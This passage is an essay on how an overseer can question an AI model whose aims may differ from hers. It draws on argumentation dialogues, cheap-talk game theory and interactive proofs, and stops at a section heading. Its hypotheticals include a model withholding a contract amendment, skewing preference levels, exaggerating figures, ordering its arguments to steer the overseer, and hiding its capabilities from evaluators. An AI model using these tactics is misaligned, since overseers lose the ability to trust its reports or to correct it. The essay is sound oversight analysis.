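The lawyer can learn from a single bit that a supplier owes her company a penalty, but not why. In an inquiry dialogue, the two parties send each other facts and rules instead of estimates, and they finish with an argument that both can inspect.

### Three kinds of dialogue

In 1995 the argumentation theorists Doug Walton and Erik Krabbe sorted dialogues by what the participants know at the start, what each wants, and what they are trying to achieve together. *Properties and complexity of some formal inter-agent dialogues* (Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud, 2003) turns three of these types into precise protocols for artificial agents. In an *information-seeking* dialogue, one party wants an answer and believes the other has it. In an *inquiry*, neither party has the answer and they work together to find it. In a *persuasion*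 dialogue, one party tries to get the other to adopt a view the other doesn't hold.

The lawyer's questioning can involve all three kinds of dialogue. She seeks information when she asks what delivery date a contract sets. The exchange becomes an inquiry when the answer also depends on something only she knows. If training has rewarded the model for winning her approval, it may be persuading her while she thinks they are conducting an inquiry.

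### Beliefs, arguments and defeat

Black and Hunter, in *An Inquiry Dialogue System* (2009), designed a system for inquiries between two cooperative agents. They had medicine in mind, where one person may have the patient's history and another may know the guidelines. They adapted their logic from work by García and Simari, and every belief in it is open to challenge.

A *belief* is a fact or a rule with a preference level, where a lower number means a stronger belief. The level might reflect the source, so that an established clinical guideline outranks a small trial. An agent's *belief base* is the finite set of beliefs it holds, which may contradict each other. An *argument* consists of a claim and its support, a set of beliefs from which the claim follows. The support must be consistent and contain nothing unnecessary. An argument is as strong as the weakest belief in its support.

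Suppose the lawyer wants to know whether a supplier owes a penalty for a delivery that arrived on 10 April. She and the model hold five beliefs between them, where ¬b means that b is false.

| Holder | Belief | Meaning | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | a | The goods arrived on 10 April | 1 |
| Lawyer | b → c | If the delivery was late, the supplier owes a penalty | 2 |
| Model | a → b | If the goods arrived on 10 April, the delivery was late | 2 |
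| Model | d | A signed amendment moved the deadline to 30 April | 1 |
| Model | d → ¬b | If the deadline moved to 30 April, the delivery was not late | 1 |

Neither party alone can argue for c, but together they can go from a to b and from b to c, which gives an argument of level 2.

One argument *attacks* another if its claim contradicts the claim of the other argument or of a smaller argument inside it. The model's argument for ¬b attacks the argument for c at the step that concludes b. An attacking argument *defeats* its target if it is at least as strong as the part it attacks. The argument for ¬b has level 1 and the argument for b has level 2, so the argument for ¬b is stronger and defeats the argument for c. The argument for b is too weak to defeat the argument for ¬b in return.

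Defeaters can have defeaters of their own, so Black and Hunter arrange the arguments in a *dialectical tree*, with the argument in question at the root and each argument's defeaters directly below it. A few conditions prevent circular arguing, such as that no argument can appear twice on the same branch. Another is that if a defeater is only as strong as its target, its own defeater must be strictly stronger than it is.

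The tree is evaluated from the bottom up. An argument with nothing below it is undefeated, and any other argument is defeated if at least one argument directly below it is undefeated. The beliefs *warrant* the root argument's claim if the root is undefeated. The tree in the penalty example has only two arguments, with the one for ¬b below the one for c. The argument for ¬b is undefeated, so the root is defeated and the pooled beliefs don't warrant the penalty.

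### How the dialogue proceeds

A *warrant inquiry* builds the tree for a topic. Within it, the agents can open *argument inquiries*, in each of which they try to build arguments from one rule. The agents alternate turns, and on each turn an agent opens an inquiry, asserts an argument, or offers to close an inquiry. An inquiry ends only when both agents offer to close it on consecutive turns.

The system keeps two kinds of public record. When an agent asserts an argument, the beliefs that support it go into that agent's *commitment store*, and the other agent can use them in its own arguments. When an agent opens an argument inquiry about a rule, the rule's conditions and conclusion go into a *query store*, a list of open questions. During that inquiry, agents may assert only arguments that answer an open question, and may open further inquiries only about rules whose conclusion answers one.

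In the warrant inquiry, the first argument an agent asserts for the topic becomes the root of the tree. After that, an agent may assert an argument only if doing so changes the tree, and may open an inquiry about a rule only if the rule's conclusion contradicts something that follows from the commitment stores. No agent may repeat an assertion or reopen an inquiry.

These rules usually allow several moves, so Black and Hunter add an *exhaustive strategy* that picks one. An agent asserts an argument if it can build a legal one from its own beliefs and the other agent's commitment store. Otherwise, it opens an inquiry about a rule it holds, if it legally can. It offers to close the dialogue only when it can do neither. An arbitrary numbering of the beliefs breaks ties, so the two belief bases and the choice of who starts determine the whole transcript.

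Here is the dialogue about the penalty.

| Move | Speaker | What happens | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lawyer | Opens a warrant inquiry about c | |
| 2 | Model | Has no way to argue for c, offers to close | |
| 3 | Lawyer | Opens an argument inquiry about b → c | b, c |
| 4 | Model | Opens an argument inquiry about a → b | a, b |
| 5 | Lawyer | Asserts a | a, b |
| 6 | Model | Asserts b, from a and a → b | a, b |
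| 7–8 | Both | Close the inquiry about a → b | b, c |
| 9 | Lawyer | Asserts c, from a, a → b and b → c | b, c |
| 10–11 | Both | Close the inquiry about b → c | |
| 12 | Model | Asserts ¬b, from d and d → ¬b | |

The tree is now complete. The agents open one more inquiry, about d → ¬b, which adds no new beliefs, and then close the dialogue without a warrant for c. They have shown only that this argument for c fails, not that c is false.

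The lawyer mentioned the arrival date because the model's rule made it an open question, so she didn't need to know in advance that it mattered. Similarly, if the model had had a rule connecting the contract's delivery month to promises made to customers, she would have mentioned her own promises. The parties also can't get stuck agreeing on 50 percent, as in the coin example, because they exchange the facts themselves.

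### What the proofs guarantee

Every dialogue that follows the strategy ends. Each agent has finitely many beliefs, so it can build only finitely many arguments and open only finitely many inquiries. It can't repeat a move, so eventually its only remaining move is to close.

Black and Hunter judge a dialogue's outcome against what a single agent would conclude if it held both belief bases, written Σ₁ ∪ Σ₂. An argument inquiry is *sound* if every argument it produces can be built from Σ₁ ∪ Σ₂, and *complete* if it produces every such argument for its open questions. A warrant inquiry is sound if it warrants its root argument only if that argument is undefeated in the tree built from Σ₁ ∪ Σ₂, and complete if it warrants the root argument whenever that argument is undefeated in that tree. They prove that all dialogues under the exhaustive strategy are sound and complete, however the beliefs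 are divided between the agents.

Soundness is easy to prove for argument inquiries. Agents assert only arguments they can build from their own beliefs and the other agent's commitment store, so everything in the stores came from one of the two belief bases, Σ₁ and Σ₂. Any argument built from the stores can therefore be built from Σ₁ ∪ Σ₂.

The completeness proof starts with any argument for an open question that the pooled beliefs support. If the support is a single fact, the agent who holds it must assert it before closing. Otherwise the argument ends with a rule, and the agent who holds that rule must open an inquiry about it, which turns the rule's conditions into open questions. The same reasoning then applies to each condition, down to single facts. In the penalty example, it leads from c to b to a.

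For warrant inquiries, the proof shows that the tree built from the commitment stores is identical to the one built from Σ₁ ∪ Σ₂ with the same root, so both give the same verdict. Every branch of the first tree appears in the second because the stores contain only what is in the belief bases. Every branch of the second appears in the first because the dialogue produces every defeater that belongs in the tree. If one agent can build a defeater alone, asserting it would change the tree, so the strategy forces the agent to assert it. If the agents can only build it together, the one who holds its final rule must open an argument inquiry, which will find the defeater because argument inquiries are complete.

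The guarantee covers only the root argument. Suppose the lawyer already knew the original deadline and could make two arguments for a penalty, one from lateness and one from damaged goods. The arbitrary numbering determines which she asserts first. If she asserted the lateness argument first, the amendment would defeat it and the dialogue would end without a warrant, even if nothing defeated the damage argument. She would have to test each argument separately before concluding that no penalty was due.

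A more basic limit is that the benchmark is the participants' joint beliefs, not the truth. If the model wrongly believes the amendment was signed, the dialogue still produces no warrant for the penalty, and this outcome is correct by the theorem's standard. Soundness means something different in interactive proofs, where it limits how often a lying prover can get a false claim accepted.

The union of beliefs may not be the best benchmark. Black and Hunter give the example of a medical student discussing a diagnosis with a consultant, where the ideal outcome might be whatever the consultant would conclude alone. An overseer who knows much less than the model is in the student's position on many questions, and if her mistaken beliefs have strong enough preference levels, they can defeat the model's correct ones.

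### When the respondent holds something back

Suppose the model withholds d, the amendment, and otherwise follows the rules. The dialogue is the same up to move 11. The model can't make its argument for ¬b without revealing d, so that argument never enters the tree. The root stays undefeated and the dialogue warrants the penalty. The company might then sue a supplier that delivered on time.

The transcript contains no false statement and no illegal move. An honest model that did not know about the amendment would have produced the same transcript, and the verdict would be correct given that model's beliefs.

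The lawyer may still get a clue, because the strategy requires agents to raise any rule they hold that contradicts the argument so far. A model that hid only d would next open an inquiry about d → ¬b, so she would learn that an amendment could change the answer and could look for one herself. If the model also hid the rule, she would get no clue.

Black and Hunter point out that checking whether an agent's moves are legal is easy, because legality depends only on the public record. Whether an agent has followed the exhaustive strategy depends on its private beliefs. The lawyer can therefore enforce the rules of the dialogue but not the disclosure that the theorems depend on. A persuasion system by Henry Prakken produces dialogues very similar to theirs, and Black and Hunter say that persuasion and inquiry differ in how the participants choose among the legal moves. Whether a respondent has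 a reason to withhold information depends on its aims, which the theorems do not cover.

The model also has to be honest about preference levels. If it disclosed everything but gave d → ¬b a level of 3 instead of 1, its argument for ¬b would be weaker than the argument for b. The attack would then fail, and the dialogue would warrant the penalty.

The agents also need a shared vocabulary. If the lawyer's rule were about "late" deliveries and the model's were about "overdue" ones, the system wouldn't treat the two words as the same term. Neither a person nor a large language model keeps its beliefs as a finite list of rules that someone could go through. "Everything relevant that the agent believes" is precise in the theorem, but it is hard to say what would count as full disclosure for a real lawyer or model.

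### The cost of being exhaustive

Black and Hunter give two reasons for agents to use a dialogue instead of pooling their beliefs, even when the goal is to reach the verdict that pooling would give. Patients and hospitals often have to keep information private, and belief bases may be too large to send. The dialogue acts as a directed search that reveals only what could bear on the topic.

The strategy limits which beliefs the agents reveal, but it can greatly increase the number of messages. Suppose a conclusion follows from a starting fact in 20 steps, and either of two facts would do at each step. The starting fact, 40 other facts and 40 rules make 81 beliefs, but they give 2^20 (1,048,576) different arguments for the conclusion. In an argument inquiry, agents following the strategy must assert every one of these arguments before they close, though sending all 81 beliefs would be far quicker.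 Black and Hunter suggest looking for strategies that shorten the dialogue, and Black's doctoral thesis contains one for warrant inquiries that builds only part of the tree and keeps the guarantees.

A shorter protocol can miss the answer. In the first inquiry protocol that Parsons and colleagues study, the agents take turns adding one rule to a chain, and the number of steps grows only in proportion to the number of beliefs. Suppose the lawyer knows that either q or r would establish p, and the model knows r. If she starts with the rule that q establishes p, the model can't continue the chain and the dialogue fails, although together they could have proved p from r. In a second version, agents offer all the relevant rules at once and can pass when they have none. This fixes the example but can still miss a proof, because agents may speak only on their turn and only about what has just come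 up.

Inquiry dialogues take computation as well as messages. Parsons and colleagues let beliefs be any statements of propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". They prove that deciding whether a belief base contains any argument for a given claim is *Σ₂ᵖ-complete*. Solving a problem in this class means deciding whether some choice works in every case. Here the choice is a set of beliefs, and the claim must hold in every combination of true and false that makes those beliefs true. As far as anyone knows, such problems would remain hard even for a computer that could solve every NP problem instantly. Thirty beliefs give more than a billion sets to consider. Deciding whether an argument has a counterargument is just as hard.

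These are worst cases for an expressive language. With simple rules like those in the penalty example, anyone can quickly check that a claim follows from its stated support by tracing the chain of rules. Parsons and colleagues therefore recommend looking at restricted languages, though they can express less. The lawyer could then verify any argument the model showed her, but she still couldn't verify that no counterargument exists, because part of one might be among the model's private beliefs.

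### How sceptical the listener should be

Agents can also differ in how carefully they check a claim before asserting or accepting it. Parsons and colleagues define three tests and give each two names.

| Test the claim must pass | Agent that asserts on this basis | Agent that accepts on this basis |
|---|---|---|
| Some argument supports it | Confident | Credulous |
| No stronger argument supports its negation | Careful | Cautious |
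| Its argument survives all known counterarguments | Thoughtful | Skeptical |

A credulous listener accepts any claim that comes with an argument, even if she has a stronger argument against it. A cautious or skeptical listener is better at resisting claims, but only when she has the information to object to them. Parsons and colleagues observe that in information-seeking and inquiry dialogues, the party who starts the conversation lacks this information by definition. The lawyer can therefore be as skeptical as the theory allows and still accept a false claim about a contract she hasn't read.

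Parsons and colleagues say that one agent *misleads* another if it convinces the other of something it would not accept itself. A confident agent can mislead a credulous one because it may assert a claim even when it has a stronger argument against it. Agents that apply the same test to their own claims as to those of others can't mislead anyone in this sense. When both agents are careful and cautious, one convinces the other of a claim only if it believes the claim more strongly than either of them believes the opposite. But this result depends on the agents following their attitudes, and Parsons and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prevent lying.

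Two thoughtful, skeptical agents can also agree on a conclusion that their combined beliefs would reject, even when both are honest. Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud (2003), in *On the Outcomes of Formal Inter-agent Dialogues*, give an example in which one agent believes a, a → b and e, while the other believes only e → ¬b. The first agent asserts b and gives its reasons, not knowing that e counts against b. The second accepts b because it doesn't know about e. An agent with all four beliefs would have rejected b, because the beliefs that lead to ¬b are stronger. In Black and Hunter's system, the second agent would have had to open an inquiry about its rule, and the first would have revealed e.

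The order of the arguments can matter too. In another example, a speaker knows two arguments for the same conclusion. If it gives the first one, the listener accepts. If it starts with the second, it reveals a fact that lets the listener object to both, and the first argument no longer works.

Parsons and colleagues prove that the order in which agents say things makes no difference to the outcome exactly when the agents end up accepting what their pooled beliefs support. Some designers may welcome a dialogue that rewards clever tactics, while others will want the result to depend on what the agents believe and not on the order in which they speak. An overseer has good reason to prefer the second kind, because if order matters, a respondent can steer her by choosing what to say first, without asserting anything it doesn't believe.

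### Truthful answers that give one side

In *Agent Strategies for ABA-based Information-seeking and Inquiry Dialogues* (2012), Fan and Toni proved similar results for *assumption-based argumentation*, in which agents attack each other's arguments by challenging the assumptions behind them. They call an agent *truthful* if it states only what it believes, and *thorough* if it also never passes while it still has something relevant to say. If both agents are thorough, a claim is acceptable given what they said exactly when it is acceptable given everything they jointly believe. The theorem holds for three standard definitions of "acceptable".

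Their example comes from the film *Twelve Angry Men*. One juror knows that the first witness's story conflicts with the second's, and that poor eyesight would make the second witness unreliable. Another juror knows that the second witness has poor eyesight. In 16 messages, they put together a defence of the accused boy that neither could have completed alone. The second juror also knows that one witness is blonde and the other is poor, but never mentions either fact because the argument doesn't depend on them.

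Fan and Toni also study *focused* dialogues, which examine only one way of proving the claim and so reveal less. If a focused dialogue between thorough agents succeeds, the claim is acceptable given their joint beliefs. A failed dialogue gives the overseer no reason to reject the claim, because another way of proving it might have succeeded.

In their theory of information-seeking dialogues, the questioner only names a topic, and the answerer supplies every argument it has for the topic but none against it. They prove that the questioner receives all of these arguments if a suitable strategy is used.

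This goal is a problem for an overseer because a model pursuing it can leave out relevant information. Suppose such a model had all five beliefs in the penalty example and the lawyer asked whether the supplier owed a penalty. It would give her the argument for a penalty and leave out the amendment, and still meet the theorem's requirements. To learn about the amendment, she would have to ask separately for reasons to think the delivery was not late. In an inquiry, the same model would have to mention the amendment without being asked.

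### Incomplete arguments

People rarely state every premise. An argument with missing parts, such as "The delivery wasn't late, because the parties agreed on it," is called an *enthymeme*. The model might mean that the parties agreed on a new deadline, while the lawyer might think they agreed to treat the goods as on time. She could then attack a premise that the model never relied on, and both might leave with the wrong idea of what the other believes.

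Black and Hunter's agents always state their full support, so this problem doesn't arise in their system. Xydis and co-authors developed dialogue systems in 2020 and 2022 that deal with incomplete arguments and the misunderstandings they cause. *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil, 2024) describes these as sound and complete inquiry dialogues. An agent can respond to an incomplete argument by asking "why?", and the argument counts only once someone has supplied the missing premises. This brings the theory closer to ordinary conversation, where people can't be expected to spell out every step.

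### Inquiry between people and AI models

Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues propose that people and large language models should reason together through inquiry dialogues, especially about decisions with an ethical side. They complain that most research on formal dialogue has studied persuasion, which is adversarial. In one example, a travel assistant offers a user beach holidays in Dubai and Miami. The user picks Miami and, when asked why, mentions a report of unethical labour practices in Dubai. The assistant books Miami and can take the user's concern into account next time.

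Their plan relies on *argument schemes*, which are templates for common kinds of argument, such as an appeal to expert opinion. Each scheme comes with critical questions about its usual weak spots. For an argument that some action would promote a value, one question is whether the action would harm another value. An overseer could use these questions to decide what to ask next, even on a subject she doesn't know well.

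In Black and Hunter's system, the preference levels are fixed before the dialogue starts, but people who disagree about values often disagree about which reasons should outweigh which. If someone says that one right takes precedence over another, the other party should be able to ask why, and the answer is an argument about how to rank arguments. Formal dialogues that allow such arguments exist, but Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues write that nobody had yet adapted them to inquiry or shown them to be sound and complete. They also call for a way to combine these dialogues with incomplete arguments, and for a formal account of how participants should change their beliefs when someone shows that they have contradicted themselves.

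In early tests, language models could identify the scheme behind an argument but confused similar schemes, as human annotators do. They also had limited ability to recognise which critical question an argument answered. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so these results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

The proposal is less convincing about honesty. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that participants are honest and exhaustive because their aims are collaborative. That may suit a travel assistant, but an overseer often questions a model partly to find out whether it can be trusted, so she can't assume it is honest. Exhaustiveness is also a problem on her side, because people forget things and tire long before raising every relevant belief.

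In *Dialogue-Based Explanations for Logical Reasoning Using Structured Argumentation*, Ho and Schlobach (2025) use dialogues to explain answers drawn from a single, inconsistent set of facts and rules. A proponent defends an answer and an opponent raises every objection the rules allow. Ho and Schlobach prove that these dialogues are sound and complete for several definitions of an acceptable answer. Because both sides use the same facts and rules, the theorems don't cover two parties with different private beliefs. The dialogues could still help a person understand why a system gave a particular answer.

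In one example, a user asks whether Victor is a researcher. The proponent says yes, because Victor teaches a graduate course, which makes him a full professor and therefore a researcher. The opponent replies that he assists on an undergraduate course, so he is a teaching assistant, and teaching assistants can't be researchers. The proponent answers that he also teaches that course, which makes him a lecturer, and lecturers can't be teaching assistants. The opponent has no reply and concedes. But someone who started from the claim that Victor is a teaching assistant could defend it just as successfully, so the system can conclude only that he is possibly a researcher. A user who saw only the first dialogue might think the question was settled.

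## What an answerer with different aims will reveal

The agents in an inquiry dialogue disclose everything they believe that bears on the topic, but a model with its own aims will disclose what serves those aims. Economists have worked out how much a listener can still learn from such a speaker, which depends on how far apart their aims are and whether the listener can check anything.

### Cheap talk

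*Cheap talk* is communication that has no direct effect on payoffs, binds nobody and can't be verified. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gave the standard model. A sender knows a number θ, and a receiver hears the sender's message and then chooses an action. The receiver wants the action to equal θ, the sender wants it to equal θ + b, and both know b. In the usual version, each loses the square of the distance between the action taken and the action they wanted.

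Suppose the lawyer must decide how much to set aside for penalties under a contract. The right amount is equally likely to be anything from zero to $1 million. The model can identify the right amount, but its training has left it aiming for her to set aside $50,000 more. In millions of dollars, b is 0.05.

If the overseer believed every figure, a model that knew the right amount was $400,000 would report $450,000. If she subtracted $50,000 from every figure, it would report $500,000. The model can add back any discount she applies, so exact figures can't be reliable in *equilibrium*, where each party's behaviour is the best response to the other's.

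Rough statements can still be reliable, because exaggerating them would move her decision past what the model wants. If two messages lead her to set aside different amounts, the model prefers whichever amount is closer to θ + b. So it sends the lower message when θ is below some cut-off and the higher one when θ is above it. She therefore learns only which interval θ lies in from each message that affects her decision.

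The amounts she chooses must also be at least 2b apart. When θ is at the cut-off, the model is indifferent between her two choices, so its ideal amount, which is b above the cut-off, lies halfway between them. Her lower choice can't be above the cut-off, because she makes it only when θ is below it. The halfway point is therefore at least b above her lower choice, so the full gap is at least 2b.

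When all values of θ are equally likely, she sets aside the midpoint of the interval she hears. The model is then indifferent at a cut-off only if the interval above it is longer by 4b than the interval below it. If the shortest of N intervals has length ℓ, the lengths add up to

Nℓ + 2N(N−1)b = 1

Since ℓ must be positive, the maximum number of messages is the largest N for which 2N(N−1)b is less than 1. For b = 0.05, N is 3, and the cut-offs are at about 0.13 and 0.47. The model can credibly say that the right amount is below $133,000, between $133,000 and $467,000, or above $467,000. For b = 0.25 or more, N is 1, so a model that wants an extra $250,000 can't convey anything.

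Her typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is about $289,000 if she ignores the model and $126,000 with the three messages. If the model wanted only $1,000 more than the right amount, 22 messages would be possible, but her typical error would still be about $18,000.

These are the most informative equilibria, and the parties may not reach them. There is also always a *babbling* equilibrium, in which the sender's messages are unrelated to the truth and the receiver ignores them (Wolitzky 2024, *Lecture 4* of an MIT course on game theory).

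### What conversation adds

Krishna and Morgan (2004), in *The art of conversation*, showed that the lawyer's taking part in a conversation helps in almost all cases, even though she has no private information in this model. It sometimes helps even when a single message would convey nothing. She contributes uncertainty about whether the conversation will continue.

The two parties can create this uncertainty without a trusted coin. They each name a number from 0 to 99 at the same time and take the last two digits of the sum. If either picks at random, every result is equally likely whatever the other picks, so neither can bias the outcome. Economists call this a *jointly controlled lottery*.

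Wolitzky works through an example with b = 0.1, where the model wants an extra $100,000. With a single message, the best equilibrium has one cut-off, at $300,000. In the conversation, the model first says whether the right amount is above or below $200,000. If it says "above", a lottery continues the conversation with probability 5/9, and the model then says whether the amount is above or below $400,000. Otherwise, she sets aside $600,000, the midpoint of the remaining range.

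Suppose the right amount is exactly $200,000, and the model, which has this figure, aims for her to set aside $300,000. If it answers "below", she sets aside $100,000, which is $200,000 short of the model's target. If it answers "above", it can get her to set aside exactly $300,000 when the conversation continues, but she sets aside $600,000 when it stops. With squared losses, the 4/9 chance that it stops and the model misses its target by $300,000 is exactly as bad as a certain miss of $200,000. If the conversation always continued, the model would answer "above", and the first answer would no longer be reliable.

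The typical error falls only from about $176,000 to $173,000, and no conversation can do better. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, proved that the average squared error is at least b(1−b)/3 however long the parties talk, even through a neutral mediator. Two rounds are enough to reach this limit when b is at most 1/8. When b is above 1/2, no form of talk helps.

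Between these values, longer conversations can help. *Straight Talk* (Chen, Goltsman and colleagues, 2017) studied a class of conversations in which each round either ends the exchange or leads to one more. For b between 1/8 and about 0.35, every additional round improves the best result in this class. Nobody has found an informative conversation for b above 0.35.

Aumann and Hart (2003), in *Long Cheap Talk*, showed that long conversations can achieve more than a single message in a much wider range of games. For games with finitely many states and actions, they also described every payoff such conversations make possible when one side is better informed. Chen and his co-authors call this description "as beautiful as it is intractable" for problems like the lawyer's.

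In practice, the lawyer would also find it hard to stop when the lottery ends the conversation, because she and the model would both gain if the model answered one more question. If the model expects her to ask it anyway, the threat of stopping has no effect, and the model has no reason to answer the first question honestly.

### Changing the terms of the exchange

The lawyer can do far better by letting the model choose the amount, within a limit. Goltsman and colleagues show that when b is at most 1/2, the best rule she can commit to lets the model choose any amount up to 1 − b. With b = 0.05, the model could set aside up to $950,000. It would usually choose $50,000 too much, but her typical error would be about $48,000, compared with $126,000 when they only talk.

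But she has to keep her word. Once the model has chosen $450,000, she can tell that the right amount is $400,000, and she will be tempted to cut the figure to that. A model that expected this would choose a higher figure. A fixed spending permission that she can't revise case by case would make her commitment more believable.

An overseer could also control what the model learns. In Ivanov's *Dynamic Information Revelation in Cheap Talk* (2015), the receiver chooses a test, the sender privately sees the result and reports it, and the receiver then chooses the next test. Ivanov found a sequence of tests that refines the sender's information and makes it in the sender's interest to report honestly at each step. An overseer could try this by releasing documents to a model in stages, but not if the model has already read them all.

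She can also ask the model to compare two options. Suppose it wants her to sign one of two drafts and doesn't care which. It will always praise a draft if she asks how good it is, but it has nothing to gain by lying about which is better. Wolitzky presents an example by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a buyer can choose either of a seller's two goods or buy nothing. The values of these three options to the buyer are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the seller says which good is better, the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the buyer benefits too.

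But the seller also gains nothing by telling the truth, so a slight preference of its own could determine the answer. A model that found one draft a little easier to work with might always call that draft better.

### Statements that the respondent can prove

In cheap-talk models, the respondent can say anything. In a second family of models, the respondent has to prove what it says, so it can withhold information but can't lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces this second family to papers by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981.

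Suppose a supplier's product has taken five safety tests, and every number of passes from 0 to 5 is equally likely. The model has the certified results and is trying to make the lawyer think well of the product. If she took silence to mean an average product, with 2.5 passes, the model would show her any result of 3, 4 or 5 passes. Silence would then mean 0, 1 or 2 passes, an average of 1, so the model would also show a result of 2. That would lower the average for silence to 0.5, so the model would show a result of 1 as well. Silence would then mean that the product failed every test, so she learns the result in every case.

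This is the *unravelling* argument. It doesn't require goodwill from the model, but its premises are demanding. The lawyer must know that the results exist and that the model has them. Showing them must take no effort or resources, and must settle the matter. She must also know which way the model is aiming to move her opinion, and assume the worst when it discloses nothing.

Full disclosure fails if some results might not exist. If half of all products were never tested, and the model can't prove that one wasn't, she will expect 2 passes when the model stays silent. A model whose product has 0 or 1 passes will therefore stay silent, and the product will look better than it is. The lawyer in the earlier dispute over a late delivery was even worse off, because the model withheld an amendment that she had no reason to suspect existed.

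Some true statements have no convenient proof, such as the statement that no two clauses of a contract conflict. If the overseer treated the lack of a proof as an admission that clauses conflict, she would reject every sound contract.

An expert can also gain by delaying a proof. Forges and Koessler studied long conversations in which an expert can prove some of its statements, and gave an example where delay leaves the expert better off whatever it knows.

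### A listener who can check one thing

An overseer often has time to check only part of a claim. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) studied a listener whose decision depends on two facts but who can check only one of them. The speaker knows both facts and always wants the listener to say yes.

Suppose a supplier has two factories, each equally likely to have any quality score from 0 to 100. The lawyer should approve the supplier if the scores add up to at least 100, but she only has time to inspect one factory. If she couldn't inspect either, the model's recommendation would be useless because the model always recommends approval, and she would be wrong half the time. If she inspects one without consulting the model and approves the supplier if that factory scores at least 50, she is wrong a quarter of the time.

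Her best rule is to ask the model to name a factory that scores at least 67, inspect that factory, and approve the supplier if the claim is true. This reduces her errors to one case in six. She still wrongly approves a supplier with scores of 80 and 10, and wrongly rejects one with 60 and 60.

A constraint that Glazer and Rubinstein call the *L-principle* prevents any rule from doing better. Consider three suppliers, each with two factories, whose scores are 60 and 60, 60 and 30, and 30 and 60. Only the first deserves approval. Whatever the model says for the first supplier, it could also say for the others. If the lawyer approves after seeing the 60 at the first factory, she would also approve the second supplier. If she approves after seeing the 60 at the second factory, she would also approve the third. If she rejects, she is wrong about the first. The probabilities of a mistake for these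 three suppliers must therefore add up to at least 1, even if she chooses at random what to inspect.

With two facts and one check, the overseer can keep her error rate to a third or less by using the better of two rules. She can reject every claim, which is wrong only when the claim is true, or she can have the model state both facts and check one at random, which catches a false claim at least half the time.

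Some claims reach that limit. For example, two documents might each name one of three delivery months, with all nine combinations equally likely, and the model might want her to believe that the months match. Checking one document doesn't help her because, as with the two coins, each fact is useless without the other. She can do no better than to reject the claim every time, and she is wrong in a third of cases.

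The best checking rule works without a promise, unlike the ceiling on the reserve. Glazer and Rubinstein show that the speaker has an optimal strategy under which the listener does best by following the rule after she hears the message. Some other equilibria are worse for her.

In *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025), a sender chooses in advance how informative a public message will be, and audience members can pay to verify it. When verification becomes cheaper, the sender's best choice is a less informative message. An overseer with better tools for checking specific claims may therefore also need rules that stop the model from making vaguer ones.

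### Models whose aims are unknown

These results assume that the sender has a definite aim, that the receiver knows that aim, and that each has adapted to the other. None of these assumptions is certain to hold for a lawyer and a trained model.

The model's lack of adaptation can help her. Suppose training has left the model with a fixed habit of overstating every reserve by $50,000. If she learns this from past cases, she can subtract $50,000 and get the exact amount, although the equilibrium allows only three messages. The habit lasts until someone retrains the model on her decisions, which will reward higher figures and make the exaggeration grow.

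Training a model to be honest may also help. Wolitzky describes work by Chen, Kartik and Sobel on senders who face a small penalty for lying. It also covers cases where the sender is occasionally honest and the receiver occasionally credulous, whatever their interests. In the reserve problem, if higher amounts also lead to higher messages and higher messages to higher reserves, only the most informative equilibrium survives, even as the penalty or the chance of honesty and credulity shrinks towards zero. Babbling is then no longer an equilibrium when b is below 0.25, but the receiver still doesn't learn the exact amount.

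Misjudging b has less predictable effects. Suppose the lawyer believes that b is 0.05 and responds to "low", "middle" and "high" with $67,000, $300,000 and $733,000. If the model actually aims for $250,000 more than the right amount, it will never answer "low", and it will answer "high" whenever the right amount is above $267,000. Her typical error will then be about $222,000. If the true b were common knowledge, she would ignore the model's answer and her typical error would be larger, at $289,000. But if the model aims for an extra $600,000, it will always answer "high", and her typical error will be $371,000, which is worse than if she had not asked.

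*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) starts from an overseer who knows neither an AI agent's preferences nor its capabilities. On one reading in the paper, "preferences" is only shorthand for coherent behaviour, so the theory doesn't require a model to want anything in the human sense. A model can also behave strategically without understanding its situation. For example, if developers retrain models whenever they detect misconduct, only the misconduct they don't detect will remain.

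In their framework, an agent can hide a capability but can't fake one, an asymmetry similar to the one in models of provable statements. In one application, a designer evaluates a model and then decides which actions to permit. If more capable models are less biased, the designer does as well as if she knew each model's capability and bias, because a capable model gains wider permissions by revealing what it can do and a weaker one can't imitate it. If more capable models are more biased, evaluation is useless, because a capable model would do better by posing as a weak one. The designer can then only offer every model the same permissions.

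Bergemann and colleagues also let the overseer set rewards, which Crawford and Sobel's receiver can't do. In one of their examples, a weak monitor sees a stronger agent's bias, perhaps by reading its written reasoning, but doesn't know the right action. By choosing from a well-designed set of reward schedules, the monitor can still get the agent to take exactly the action the human wants, even if the monitor is biased too.

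The reserve problem shows why the monitor doesn't need to know the right action. A penalty of the right size on each dollar set aside cancels the model's bias toward reserving an extra $50,000. The model then chooses the right amount, although the lawyer never learns independently what that amount is. But she has to know the bias accurately. If she sets the penalty for a bias of $50,000 and the actual bias is $250,000, the reserve will be $200,000 too high.

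## Checking an untrusted answerer with random challenges

An *interactive proof* protects the lawyer however the model behaves, so she doesn't need to know anything about its aims, whereas she would need to know its bias to set a matching penalty. But she does need questions the model can't predict and a claim precise enough to calculate with.

*On the Complexity of Interactive Proof with Bounded Communication* (Goldreich and Håstad, 1997) uses the standard definition of an interactive proof. A prover and a verifier have the same input, such as the text of a contract, and the prover makes a claim about it. The verifier can make random choices, and her computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. They exchange messages, and then she accepts or rejects the claim. *Completeness* means that if the claim is true, an honest prover gets her to accept with probability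 at least 2/3. *Soundness* means that if the claim is false, she accepts with probability at most 1/3, whatever strategy the prover follows.

The one-third limit on the chance of error is only a convention. If the verifier runs the whole exchange 101 times and takes the majority verdict, the chance of a wrong verdict falls below one in 3,000.

Interactive proofs are judged by whether the claim is true, while inquiry dialogues are judged by the participants' joint beliefs. But both parties to an interactive proof must have the same input, so it addresses the gap in computing power but not the gap in information. If the model has kept an amendment out of the file, even a perfect proof about the file won't reveal it.

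### A test with one-bit answers

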